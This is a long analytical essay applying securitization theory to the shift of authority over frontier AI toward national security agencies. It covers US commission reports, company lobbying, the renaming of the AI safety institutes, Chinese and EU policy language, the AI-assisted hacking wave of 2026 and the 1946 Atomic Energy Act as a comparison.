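# Securitization of AI and the shift of authority to national security agencies

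## What securitization theory says and what it predicts for AI

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of the field, traces the approach to Copenhagen in the late 1980s. Researchers have since used it to study migration, disease, climate change and cyber-security. For artificial intelligence, it bears on whether authority over frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, will shift to national security agencies.

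Securitization theory tries to explain how calling an AI model a security matter might move decisions about it from one decision-maker to another. Suppose a US company has trained a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The company could decide alone whether to release it, to whom, and after what tests. Congress could instead set conditions by law and leave the testing to a civilian body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an AI-testing unit in the Commerce Department. Or the decision could fall to the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence and code-breaking agency within the defense department. These decision-makers differ in what they publish, whom they consult, and which mistakes they fear most.

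### From a claim to emergency powers

The founding text is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, places the book in a dispute over the meaning of "security". The word had traditionally meant a state's military defense against outsiders, but a new generation of scholars wanted it to cover poverty, human rights and the environment too. Buzan, Wæver and their collaborators, who became known as the Copenhagen School, thought this unwise because the word implies state action and emergency whatever it is applied to. They kept the narrow meaning, in which security is about survival, and asked how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of survival.

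In securitization theory, a speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general, claims that something threatens the survival of a referent object. The referent object is whatever the speaker wants to protect, most often the state, though it can be an economy, a religious community or an ecosystem. The speaker asks for extraordinary measures, which bypass the usual rules, such as secrecy, emergency powers or exemption from review. An audience, made up of those whose acceptance the speaker needs, then accepts or rejects the claim. The audience may be legislators, officials, companies or the public.

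Calling something a mortal danger is only a securitizing move until the audience accepts the claim. If the audience rejects it, the securitization has failed, according to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*. For example, a senator who calls a chatbot a mortal danger to the United States but wins no votes has only made a move. Alarming statements about AI are easy to make and collect, but even a large number of them proves only that people have tried to securitize AI.

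The philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the idea that a claim can do something as well as describe something, and he called such utterances speech acts. A person who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it. Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* treats the word "security" as a speech act. An official who says it claims "a special right" to use whatever means will stop the danger. Wæver wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", and that people in power can use the label when they want control of an issue.

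Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed every issue on a scale from non-political to political to securitized. The state does not deal with a non-political issue, and nobody debates it in public. When an issue is political, governments make decisions about it, spend money on it and argue over it under the usual rules. When it is securitized, the claim of mortal danger "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". The release of an AI model is non-political while the company decides alone and no one asks questions. It becomes political when a legislature debates a licensing law, and securitized when officials block the release under special powers, refuse to give their reasons, and enough people accept this because they agree that survival is at stake. A strict law with heavy fines is still political if legislators passed it in the open and a court can review it.

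Desecuritization is the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics. Wæver generally preferred it, and his slogan was "less security, more politics". Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) describes four forms of it. In the first, rivals stop treating a particular matter as a threat while their larger conflict continues, as in the Cold War détente that Wæver had studied. In the second, a new threat replaces the old one. In the third, the parties resolve the danger itself. In the fourth, the issue drops out of public view, and the people at risk go unheard. The fourth form is a reason for caution about desecuritization as a goal, since an AI policy could lose its emergency powers and still get no public debate.

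Scholars disagree about how extraordinary a measure must be to count as securitization. The Copenhagen School's test is whether actors break free of rules. Floyd notes that other scholars object to this test because actors in liberal democracies often securitize issues without exceptional policies. Balzacq and his co-authors cite Tugba Basaran's work on waiting zones inside airports, which look like an exception to normal legal protection but which governments often set up through ordinary laws. The threshold is especially hard to set for AI, because almost no measure would meet a test as strict as a suspended constitution, and almost every measure would meet one that counts any rule mentioning security.

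*Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) offers a more usable test. It separates a speaker's effect on an audience's feelings from the effect on rights and duties. Feelings are hard to observe, but changes in rights and duties can be traced by looking at who may now decide, who must now comply, and who has lost the right to be told why. On this reading, a quiet change in an agency's authority can count as securitization, provided that a claim about survival justified it.

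### Who has to accept the claim

The audience is the weakest part of the original theory. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde required only that a claim gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and Balzacq and colleagues point out that nobody can say how to measure resonance. Stritzel (2007) saw a deeper tension in the theory. The audience seems superfluous if uttering the word "security" itself securitizes an issue, but if the audience decides, the utterance is only an attempt at persuasion.

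Thierry Balzacq's revision of the theory treats securitization as a strategic practice whose result depends on the circumstances, on what the audience already tends to believe, and on how much power the speaker and audience each have. The circumstances include the immediate occasion, such as a summit or a committee meeting, and the wider culture and institutions around it. Listeners will presumably accept a warning about a rival's AI more readily in a closed briefing during a trade war than at a scientific conference in a quiet year.

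Balzacq and his co-authors also stress that one claim can have several audiences with different powers. In an example they take from Paul Roe, Tony Blair lacked the public's moral support for invading Iraq in 2003 but had the vote in Parliament that he needed to go ahead. They call the audience that can empower someone to act the "enabling audience". For a frontier model, that audience might be very small, such as a congressional committee, a department head with existing legal authority, or a few companies whose cooperation the government needs. Polls showing an indifferent public would then be weak evidence about whether securitization had happened.

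Evidence that the audience has accepted the claim should be separate from the policy change that follows. It could include votes, testimony, court rulings that defer to the government, or internal documents in which officials repeat the claim as a reason for acting. One proposal is to treat the policy change itself as the sign of acceptance. But policies change by degrees, and if acceptance means that measures followed, then "acceptance leads to extraordinary measures" is true by definition and no evidence could count against it.

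### Security without speeches

Scholars around Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, often labelled the Paris School, think the Copenhagen School studied the wrong people. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues 2010), an essay Bigo co-wrote, argues that the focus on politicians' words misses the daily work of police officers, border guards, intelligence officers and the private firms that serve them. These professionals run databases, profile populations and assess risks. They also compete for budgets and areas of responsibility, and they draw authority from the belief that they know more than outsiders about the danger. On this account, migration became a security issue in Europe largely through such routines. Bigo describes how professionals came to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as one continuous problem, so that other views of them, for instance as matters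 of social inequality, became less influential.

Securitization can happen without an announcement. Huysmans describes security policy as a gradual process that earlier developments have already shaped, and his *What's in an act?* points to banal "little security nothings" that displace the dramatic speech. In AI, for example, an agency with cleared staff and classified computers might offer to test a company's model, and the company might agree because the help is useful. If this repeats with each new model, everyone involved could come to treat the agency's approval as a condition of release. A researcher who searched only for speeches would miss this change.

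Such arrangements may also be hard to undo. The 2010 essay argues that when armies take on counter-terrorism at home, the old division of labor does not automatically return after the emergency, because the work has changed the professions themselves. Hansen, in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, defends the Copenhagen view against part of this argument. Where a security practice runs without any speech to justify it, the audience may have accepted the justification so often that nobody needs to repeat it. If the audience never accepted one, critics can publicize the practice, and the responsible politicians must then defend it or cut it back.

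The dispute affects what researchers find. Most scholars who studied asylum and migration in the European Union concluded that securitization had succeeded there. Christina Boswell studied the period after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and concluded that securitization had mostly not occurred, since few politicians publicly linked migrants with terrorism. Balzacq and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how much weight each side gives to words and to practices. For the same reason, researchers could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the United States has securitized AI. The evidence should therefore include staffing, contracts and testing procedures as well as speeches and votes.

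### The nation or humanity

AI is an unusual candidate for securitization because people make claims of mortal danger on behalf of two different referent objects, the nation and humanity. In national securitization, the nation needs protection, usually from a rival state that might get the technology first. In the other version, humanity needs protection from the technology itself, whoever builds it. Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) calls securitization above the level of the nation "macrosecuritization". Both kinds of claim can use the word "existential" about the same model, but the remedy is to go faster if the danger is that a rival wins, and for everyone to slow down if the danger is the technology.

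The theory gives some reason to expect that a claim about a threat to the nation will win acceptance more easily than one about a threat to humanity. The Copenhagen School concentrated on the middle level of world politics, that of states and similar groups. These groups readily present each other as threats, whereas a claim about the whole international system has trouble finding an audience. A legislature can accept a claim on behalf of its nation and then vote money and powers, but humanity has no comparable body. Nathan Sears later wrote a thesis on how great-power rivalry defeats claims about threats to humanity.

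In an older argument about the environment, Wæver doubted that pollution fitted the language of security, because security has traditionally been a contest between wills and nobody pollutes in order to conquer. An AI accident is like pollution in this respect, while a rival state's AI program fits the traditional idea of a security threat. So when a scientist warns that AI endangers everyone, officials may act instead on the danger of another country building it first. That is a conjecture from the theory, and the history of AI policy could prove it wrong.

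### When the danger is real

A threat can be real and still be securitized. If a foreign army crosses the border, a government that responds with emergency powers has securitized a real danger. Critical Legal Thinking compares terrorism with traffic accidents, which kill far more people each year but do not lead governments to suspend civil rights. Terrorism is also a real danger, but the comparison shows that the death toll does not determine whether a problem is treated as an emergency.

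Wæver hoped that asking people why they call something a security issue could make desecuritization work as an ethical strategy. Floyd replies that most people do so because they think the threat is real, and that the Copenhagen School has no way to show when they are wrong. Some critics go further and want to securitize climate change to mobilize resources against it. Floyd's own theory in *The morality of security*, the subject of a symposium by Floyd, Loader and colleagues, concerns when securitization is just.

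The theory is harder to test when the danger is real. Suppose a model becomes able to hack into power stations, officials call it a national security threat, and the NSA starts testing it. The label may have led the NSA to get involved, or it may have done so because of the danger itself, since it employs people who understand hacking.

Three comparisons help to separate the effects of the danger from those of the security label. The first compares when authority moved with when the model's abilities jumped and when the language changed. The second compares the case with a similar danger that officials described differently, in another country or field. The third compares the measures with the danger. Measures that follow from the danger should match it, and the more they extend into matters it does not affect, the larger the label's role probably is. Jeremy Youde found a poor match in his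 study of avian flu, which the 2016 review summarizes. Treating the disease as a security issue encouraged governments to use armed forces for a health problem and to pour resources into one threat at the expense of others.

According to Vuori, Wæver rejects the idea that certain conditions produce securitization and securitization then produces certain effects, because it treats political choices as mechanical outcomes and absolves the people who made them. Vuori agrees that none of this is deterministic, but adds that the effects of securitization are easier to identify than its causes. The three claims below are about effects. They are hypotheses drawn from the theory, and Wæver might well not endorse them.

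Balzacq and his co-authors complain that the literature dwells on securitizations that succeeded. Nuclear policy after 1945 and US biodefense after 2001 are both examples of this, so they can show what follows once an audience accepts a security claim, but not how often audiences accept one.

### Three claims and their tests

The first claim is that when an audience accepts AI as a national security matter, authority over it moves to defense and intelligence agencies. Wæver's "special right" implies this, since somebody must exercise the right, and the Paris School describes a body of professionals ready to do so. Stefan Elbe raised the same worry about HIV/AIDS, warning that framing it as a security issue could push responses "away from civil society toward military and intelligence organizations".

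Testing this prediction means comparing a security agency's authority with what a civilian agency decides, or would have decided, because any regulation shifts power from companies to the government. The prediction would be supported if officials' acceptance of the threat claim led to a security agency gaining a veto over releases, taking over testing that a civilian body used to do, or receiving the money and staff for that testing. The case would be stronger if the agency's role spread from hacking, where it has expertise, to questions where it has none, or if the role outlasted the danger. Evidence against the prediction would be security agencies that advise while civilians keep the final say, a law that gives the decision to a civilian regulator despite loud talk of national security, or a transfer that was well under way before anyone described AI as a security threat.

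The theory also predicts that public deliberation will narrow. Hansen explains that securitization implies a right to keep information from the public, and that people who lack this information may be unable to press for a return to normal politics even if they would have wanted one. The narrowing can therefore sustain itself. Signs of it would be classified test results, closed hearings, outside researchers losing access, and courts declining to examine the government's reasons.

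Alarm about AI may instead open debate. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde themselves observed that attempts to securitize the environment mostly just politicized it, meaning that the issue rose up the agenda but stayed within normal politics. If warnings about AI produce open hearings, published evaluations and contested votes, the claim that alarm closes debate would be in doubt. The amount of discussion is a poor measure, because a country can discuss AI risk endlessly while the facts about a particular model stay secret. Companies also kept a lot secret before any agency asked them to, so the useful comparison is between what outsiders could learn before and after AI was treated as a security issue.

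The last claim is that securitization increases racing, meaning faster and less careful development for fear that a rival will get there first. Two strands of the theory support this claim. One is the security dilemma, an older idea in international relations. A state arms itself for protection, but its neighbors cannot tell whether it means to defend or attack, so they take precautions of their own and everyone ends up less safe. The other is Wæver's reading of Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Once two sides see their dispute as a test of wills that decides survival, each has reason to use everything it has, whatever the dispute was originally about.

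This claim is the hardest to test because commercial competition would make AI companies hurry anyway. Evidence for it would have to show that governments or companies shortened safety tests, waived rules or raised spending because of the rival state. Private documents are better evidence than speeches, because a company that wants a subsidy or a lighter rule has a strong incentive to mention the rival in public. Similar moves by the rival would strengthen the case. The case would be weaker if the pace of development did not change when the language did, if security officials held releases back, or if the rivals agreed on limits because both were frightened.

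Release dates alone can mislead, because a government might delay a model's public release while rushing to use it in secret. Better measures are how long the tests last and whether a failed test stops anything. Fear for one referent object, the nation, should speed up development, while fear for the other, humanity, should slow it down. If officials and companies hurry just as much whichever one they describe as threatened, that description is probably not what drives them.

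## How AI came to be presented as a national security threat

The claim that AI threatens the nation entered US policy through advisory commissions, and politicians and companies took it up later. Congress created the first commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in a 2018 defense bill. According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress, the secretary of defense and the secretary of commerce chose the commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

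### Two commissions and one rival

The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some. They feared AI tools would be "weapons of first resort in future conflicts" and expected states, criminals and terrorists to carry out AI-powered cyberattacks.

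Most of what the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked for was ordinary politics. It wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, an academy to train digital staff for the government, and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories and $40 billion for AI research. It compared the spending to the Interstate Highway System, which Congress funded by open vote. The commission also wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, but this concerned how those agencies use AI and gave them no authority over what companies release.

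Congress seems to have accepted part of the argument. The commission had also recommended "choke points" to slow China down. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) links the commission's recommendations to the Innovation and Competition Act, a large package on competition with China that the Senate passed in 2021.

In 2023, the claim that AI threatens humanity as a whole, rather than a particular nation, briefly gained prominence. In May, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. China could attend as a partner because the declared danger was the technology rather than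 a rival country.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a government project to build superintelligence in his essay *Situational Awareness*. The idea gained official standing that November, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The report recommended racing China to artificial general intelligence (AGI) with "a Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. It defined AGI rather loosely, as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain.

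USCC asked that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and that the secretary of defense give the AI supply chain a "DX rating". This is the highest priority for defense orders, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others. Private customers would have to wait behind those orders, so the rating comes closer to an extraordinary measure than anything Schmidt and Work requested in their letter.

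The commission's own findings gave this recommendation little support. The commission judged that the United States was ahead in AI models, total computing power and access to advanced chips, and that China was "having mixed success". Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". None of the key findings on AI mentions or gives evidence of a Chinese program to build AGI, though one may have existed in secret.

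### Vance in Paris

In February 2025, Axios (2025) described broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the new Trump administration planned much regulation of AI. Vice President JD Vance combined these two positions on February 11 at the Paris summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told leaders that his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and promised that companies would build the most powerful systems in the United States with American chips. He added that foreign governments should not put more pressure on US technology companies.

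Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* records a short passage on security, in which Vance accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech. He said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, and that the administration would block such efforts "full stop". He named no country in this passage. Most of the speech presented AI as a source of jobs and growth, and treated regulators as the more immediate danger. It was a half-hearted securitizing move, but it paired a foreign threat with a request for fewer rules, and companies did the same a month later.

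### What companies asked for

The administration invited public comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 of them. Just Security lists comments from AI companies, think tanks, civil liberties advocates and news publishers. An open consultation with published comments is ordinary politics, whatever language the commenters use.

OpenAI (2025) used security language throughout. In a reply of March 13, signed by its vice president for global affairs, Chris Lehane, the company described a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "determined to overtake us by 2030". It cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model had come out in January, as proof that the US lead was narrow and shrinking. It then used the rival to justify a long list of requests:

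- Federal law should override state laws on the security of frontier models. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, and OpenAI argued that China gains when such laws bind American companies but not Chinese ones.
- Copyright law should let American companies keep training on protected works, since Chinese developers would probably use the same data anyway.
- Export controls should keep American AI from China while helping US companies win customers almost everywhere else.
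- The government should support data centers and energy, and adopt AI faster itself.

One test of the security label is whether the measures it is used to justify address the danger. If the danger is that China steals a model or uses one in a cyberattack, a copyright rule has almost nothing to do with it. OpenAI argues that the American lead is so small that any cost to American developers helps China. That argument is coherent, but it would turn nearly every law that costs an AI company money into a security question.

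OpenAI was more cautious about who should be in charge. It proposed a voluntary partnership under the Commerce Department, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", which would be the companies' single point of contact with the government. Federal agencies would provide secure premises for testing and share classified intelligence about threats. Participating companies would be protected from liability under state law and would still decide whether to release their models.

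Other companies described the same contest. Google wrote that policy would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes this line and argues that cutting rules to win such a contest makes every country less safe. Anthropic cited the rivalry as a reason for more government involvement. Its March 2025 reply urged the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, test models for national security risks, tighten controls on chip exports and open classified channels between AI developers and intelligence agencies.

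| Text | Speaker | What needs protection | Rival | Main requests | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Work, 2021 | Leaders of a commission that Congress created | US prosperity, security and welfare | China | Public spending, a White House council, faster military use of AI | Congress and the president |
| USCC, 2024 | A commission that advises Congress | US economic and military leadership | China | A state-backed race to AGI, priority for AI in defense orders | Congress |
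| Vance, 2025 | The vice president | The US lead in AI, free expression | Unnamed "hostile foreign adversaries" | Light regulation at home and abroad | Foreign leaders and technology companies |
| OpenAI, 2025 | An AI company | American-led "democratic AI" | The CCP | Relief from state laws, favorable copyright rules, export controls | The White House science office |

The rival stayed much the same from 2021 to 2025, but the requests changed from public spending to wartime mobilization and then to relief from regulation. None of the four asked for a security agency to decide which models companies may release, so the later shift of that authority was not a direct response to these requests.

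### From "safety" to "security"

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after Vance's speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The government's announcement listed the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry, and a partnership with the defense ministry's science laboratory. But Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which was partly true because it had already tested models for biological and cyber risks under the old name.

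The US institute became CAISI on June 3, 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but he gave the renamed center a remit that was mostly national security. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It would also examine foreign models for back doors, work with the defense department and the intelligence agencies, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The remit omitted the broader harms to individuals and society that the old institute had included in its mission.

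This remit resembles what OpenAI had proposed in March, including the voluntary agreements and the tests of foreign models. The company's lobbying may not have caused this, because the institute had already begun security work under President Biden. In November 2024, it was chairing a task force on testing AI for national security risks, with members from the Defense Department and the NSA. The renaming narrowed the institute's remit to work that was already under way.

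The institutes' names are a poor guide to their work. Britain put "security" in its institute's name and the United States chose "standards and innovation", but both governments dropped work on the social harms of AI and kept work on weapons and hacking. Both institutes stayed in civilian departments, and neither gained legal power to stop the release of an AI model.

### Security language in China and Europe

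In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) studied official discourse on AI and argues that the Chinese government presents AI as a security issue to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness and regime survival make these audiences receptive, and rivalry with other great powers makes them more so. Zeng also thinks the strategy could backfire, because it pushes China toward an inward-looking techno-nationalism that would damage its AI industry and its hopes of leadership.

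Even in a one-party state, the central government has reason to persuade others, because provinces and cities carry out much of China's technology policy and have interests of their own. In its 2017 AI development plan, Beijing told them to build new AI industries and industrial parks, and left them to compete within broad limits. Bartley describes local governments that put economic gains first while the central government worried about defense and global competition. Beijing had set a goal of 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2025, but estimates for 2024 put the figure at about 30 percent.

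The audience repeated the slogans but went on pursuing growth. Since 2022 the central government has relied more on direct coordination, and in July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly criticized "reckless investment" by local governments in strategic industries. Bartley attributes much of the tightening to American export controls, which cut China off from foreign chips that local subsidies could not replace.

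A security claim can also lead to stricter rules for companies. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes how the success of OpenAI's chatbot alarmed Beijing, which saw it as a sign that China was falling behind and as a danger to its official ideology and its regime. The government responded by regulating generative AI. Vance, in Paris, had cited a foreign threat to argue against stricter rules, so the effect on regulation depends heavily on what the speaker wants to protect.

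Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official language in the European Union, the United States and China directly. Their corpus covers laws, executive orders and strategy documents from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They turned each set of texts into a network of terms and linked two terms when these appeared close together more often than chance would predict. A window of 15 words moved through the text, and for each pair of terms x and y they computed a score called normalized pointwise mutual information:

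NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also measured how many links each term has and how strongly it connects to other well-connected terms. They treat a high value on the second measure as a sign of where governing happens.

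In the EU texts, "safety" is most closely associated with "health" (0.517), and the terms best connected to other central terms concern certification, such as "conformity assessment". Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product that needs a certificate. In the US texts, "safety" is associated with "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342), and the best-connected terms are fields of use: education, employment, finance, justice and health. Guo and Zhang interpret this as a market-oriented approach that manages risk sector by sector. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, is most closely associated with "stability" (0.242), and the best-connected terms concern generated content and its labelling. They interpret this as China governing AI as part of the infrastructure of social order.

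The leading terms in the US texts are all civilian. The absence of China and the military is surprising after the warnings of 2021 and 2024. The link between "safety" and "security" is even weaker in the US texts (0.154) than in the EU ones (0.319). Threat claims in commission reports had evidently not come to dominate the documents that governed AI. However, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, so part of this corpus describes a policy that is no longer in force.

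The American word associations also rest on very little text. Guo and Zhang count "robustness" and "reliability" in only 15 windows each. Because a 15-word window that moves one word at a time passes over each word 15 times, each term probably occurs only once in the whole US corpus. The European link between safety and health has much more support, with 715 shared windows, and the Chinese link to stability has 128.

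Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have securitized AI, and ask what happened afterwards. This applies the term too broadly. The EU's AI Act is an ordinary law, so by the Copenhagen School's standard it is political rather than securitized. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so always translating it as "security" makes even a rule about labelling videos look like securitization.

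### Who accepted the claim

Congress is the audience with the most power to act on these warnings, and it has accepted some and refused others. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Abiri notes that its supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. Many of those senators had backed other measures against China, so they presumably accepted that the two countries were rivals but rejected the moratorium as a response. In December 2025 President Trump pursued something close to what Congress had refused, through an executive order that directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court.

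American public opinion shows a similar split. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organization Schmidt founded after the AI commission closed, surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025. About 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The finding on rules is more credible because a sponsor with Schmidt's views had no obvious reason to want it.

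An earlier experiment tested how framing affects opinion. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults in 2018. They randomly assigned respondents to read different short texts about AI and US-China relations, then asked whether the US should invest more in military AI to keep up with China and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Respondents agreed moderately with both policies, but those who had read about the risk of war favored cooperation over investment. People can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and conclude that the rivals should slow down together. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and both surveys predate the cyberattacks of 2026, so neither shows how Americans react to a danger they have experienced themselves.

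*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) uses construal-level theory to explain why some AI systems should be easier to securitize than others. According to this psychological theory, people think about distant things in abstract terms and about near things in concrete detail. Engineers and users know a commercial chatbot's mistakes from daily experience, which gives them reason to doubt claims that it threatens civilization. Almost nobody outside the secret services has seen a rival's classified military system, so people have no experience to weigh against a frightening description of it and are more likely to accept it.

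On this account, a government can make securitization easier by classifying a program, since secrecy creates the distance on which abstract fear depends. Max adds two other conditions: the technology must plausibly be heading toward decisive military uses, and a wider rivalry must have prepared the audience. The argument is theoretical and comes with no survey data. It fits the USCC recommendation well, because AGI did not exist and the Chinese program to build it was invisible. It fits hacking less well, because hospital staff whose computers an attacker has locked know the danger firsthand and may want emergency measures all the more. But they may only want better backups, the practical attitude Max expects from direct experience.

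### Did the claim or the capability come first?

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), Leicht argued that people who claimed only to foresee the securitization of AI were helping to bring it about. Leicht uses the term for a result, the movement of control over AI from civilian and commercial hands to the national security world. The immediate target was *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that rival powers threaten sabotage to deter one another from building destabilizing AI. Leicht objected that they, like Aschenbrenner before them, took it for granted that the security agencies would step in.

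Some people gain from predicting that AI will be securitized. Leading AI developers could use close ties to the government to keep new competitors out, and companies that sell AI to the military could win long contracts. Safety advocates might find Republicans readier to control a strategic weapon than to regulate a consumer product. Policy organizations then see where the debate is going and recast their own proposals in security terms. Leicht jokes about the rush to "rename the safety institute". Officials hear the same message from all sides, and the debate shifts from whether to securitize AI to how.

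A prediction from an interested party can still be right, but Leicht also had evidence that the shift was not inevitable. Defense contracts for AI were a tiny part of the military budget, and there was no sign that the Pentagon was hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a large scale. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits. Private investors were already paying for rapid progress, so the government had less reason to take over than it had with the atomic bomb.

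This evidence also limits Leicht's own argument. By then, four years after Schmidt and Work's letter, talk of a contest with China had shifted very little authority to security agencies. If the prophecy is self-fulfilling, it takes effect slowly or depends partly on other events.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. AI also became very good at finding the flaws that attackers use. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) puts the number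 recorded by mid-November at more than 100,000, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws has doubled along with the total.

The commission reports, the Paris speech, OpenAI's reply and both renamings all came before this wave of attacks, which is evidence against the view that AI's capabilities forced the use of national security language from the start. At most, some of the speakers were responding to a danger they expected. Schmidt and Work correctly predicted AI-powered cyberattacks in 2021. The attacks do not, however, confirm USCC's claim of a race to AGI.

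The capability explanation is much stronger for 2026. A government facing these attacks would turn to its cyber specialists even if nobody had mentioned a Manhattan Project. Executive Order 14409, under which the US government designates certain frontier models because of their cyber capabilities, at least addresses the danger that materialized, unlike OpenAI's copyright request. But the British agency's account gives only limited support to extraordinary measures. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Attackers also used cheap open models and illicitly resold access, so controlling the release of the newest American models would have stopped only some of the attacks.

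Leicht's explanation still accounts for which agencies were already in position when the attacks came, which the attacks themselves cannot explain. By the autumn of 2026, CAISI had worked mainly on hacking and weapons for more than a year, with the defense department and the intelligence agencies as its assigned partners.

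## What happened when nuclear energy was treated as a security matter

The United States had accepted nuclear energy as a matter of survival before it had any law on the subject. In August 1945 the Army controlled nearly all nuclear work because it had run the Manhattan Project. Congress and President Harry Truman then had to decide who would have that authority in peacetime. If authority goes to security agencies once people accept a claim of mortal danger, one would expect the Army to have kept it.

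### Civilian control and military demand

The Army helped draft the May-Johnson bill, which would have set up a commission with sweeping powers over atomic research and production. On October 3, 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill alongside the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. They argued that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many of the project's scientists objected. The bill stalled in the Senate because some provisions seemed to allow continued military influence, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

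The scientists campaigned for a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, and Truman eventually supported it. Groves complained that it would put atomic weapons in civilian custody, but Congress passed it, and Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on August 1. The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency with five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and every plant capable of making enough for a bomb. It could build weapons only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year.

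The prediction was wrong about formal authority. Almost everyone involved agreed that the danger was mortal, but the Army still lost control to civilians after most of a year of open argument. Congress nevertheless gave the new civilian agency good reason to spend most of its time on military work. It made every civilian purpose in the Act subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". An officer had to run the division for military applications. A Military Liaison Committee from the War and Navy departments could take any decision it disliked to the service secretaries, who could appeal to the president, a route that hospitals and power companies did not have.

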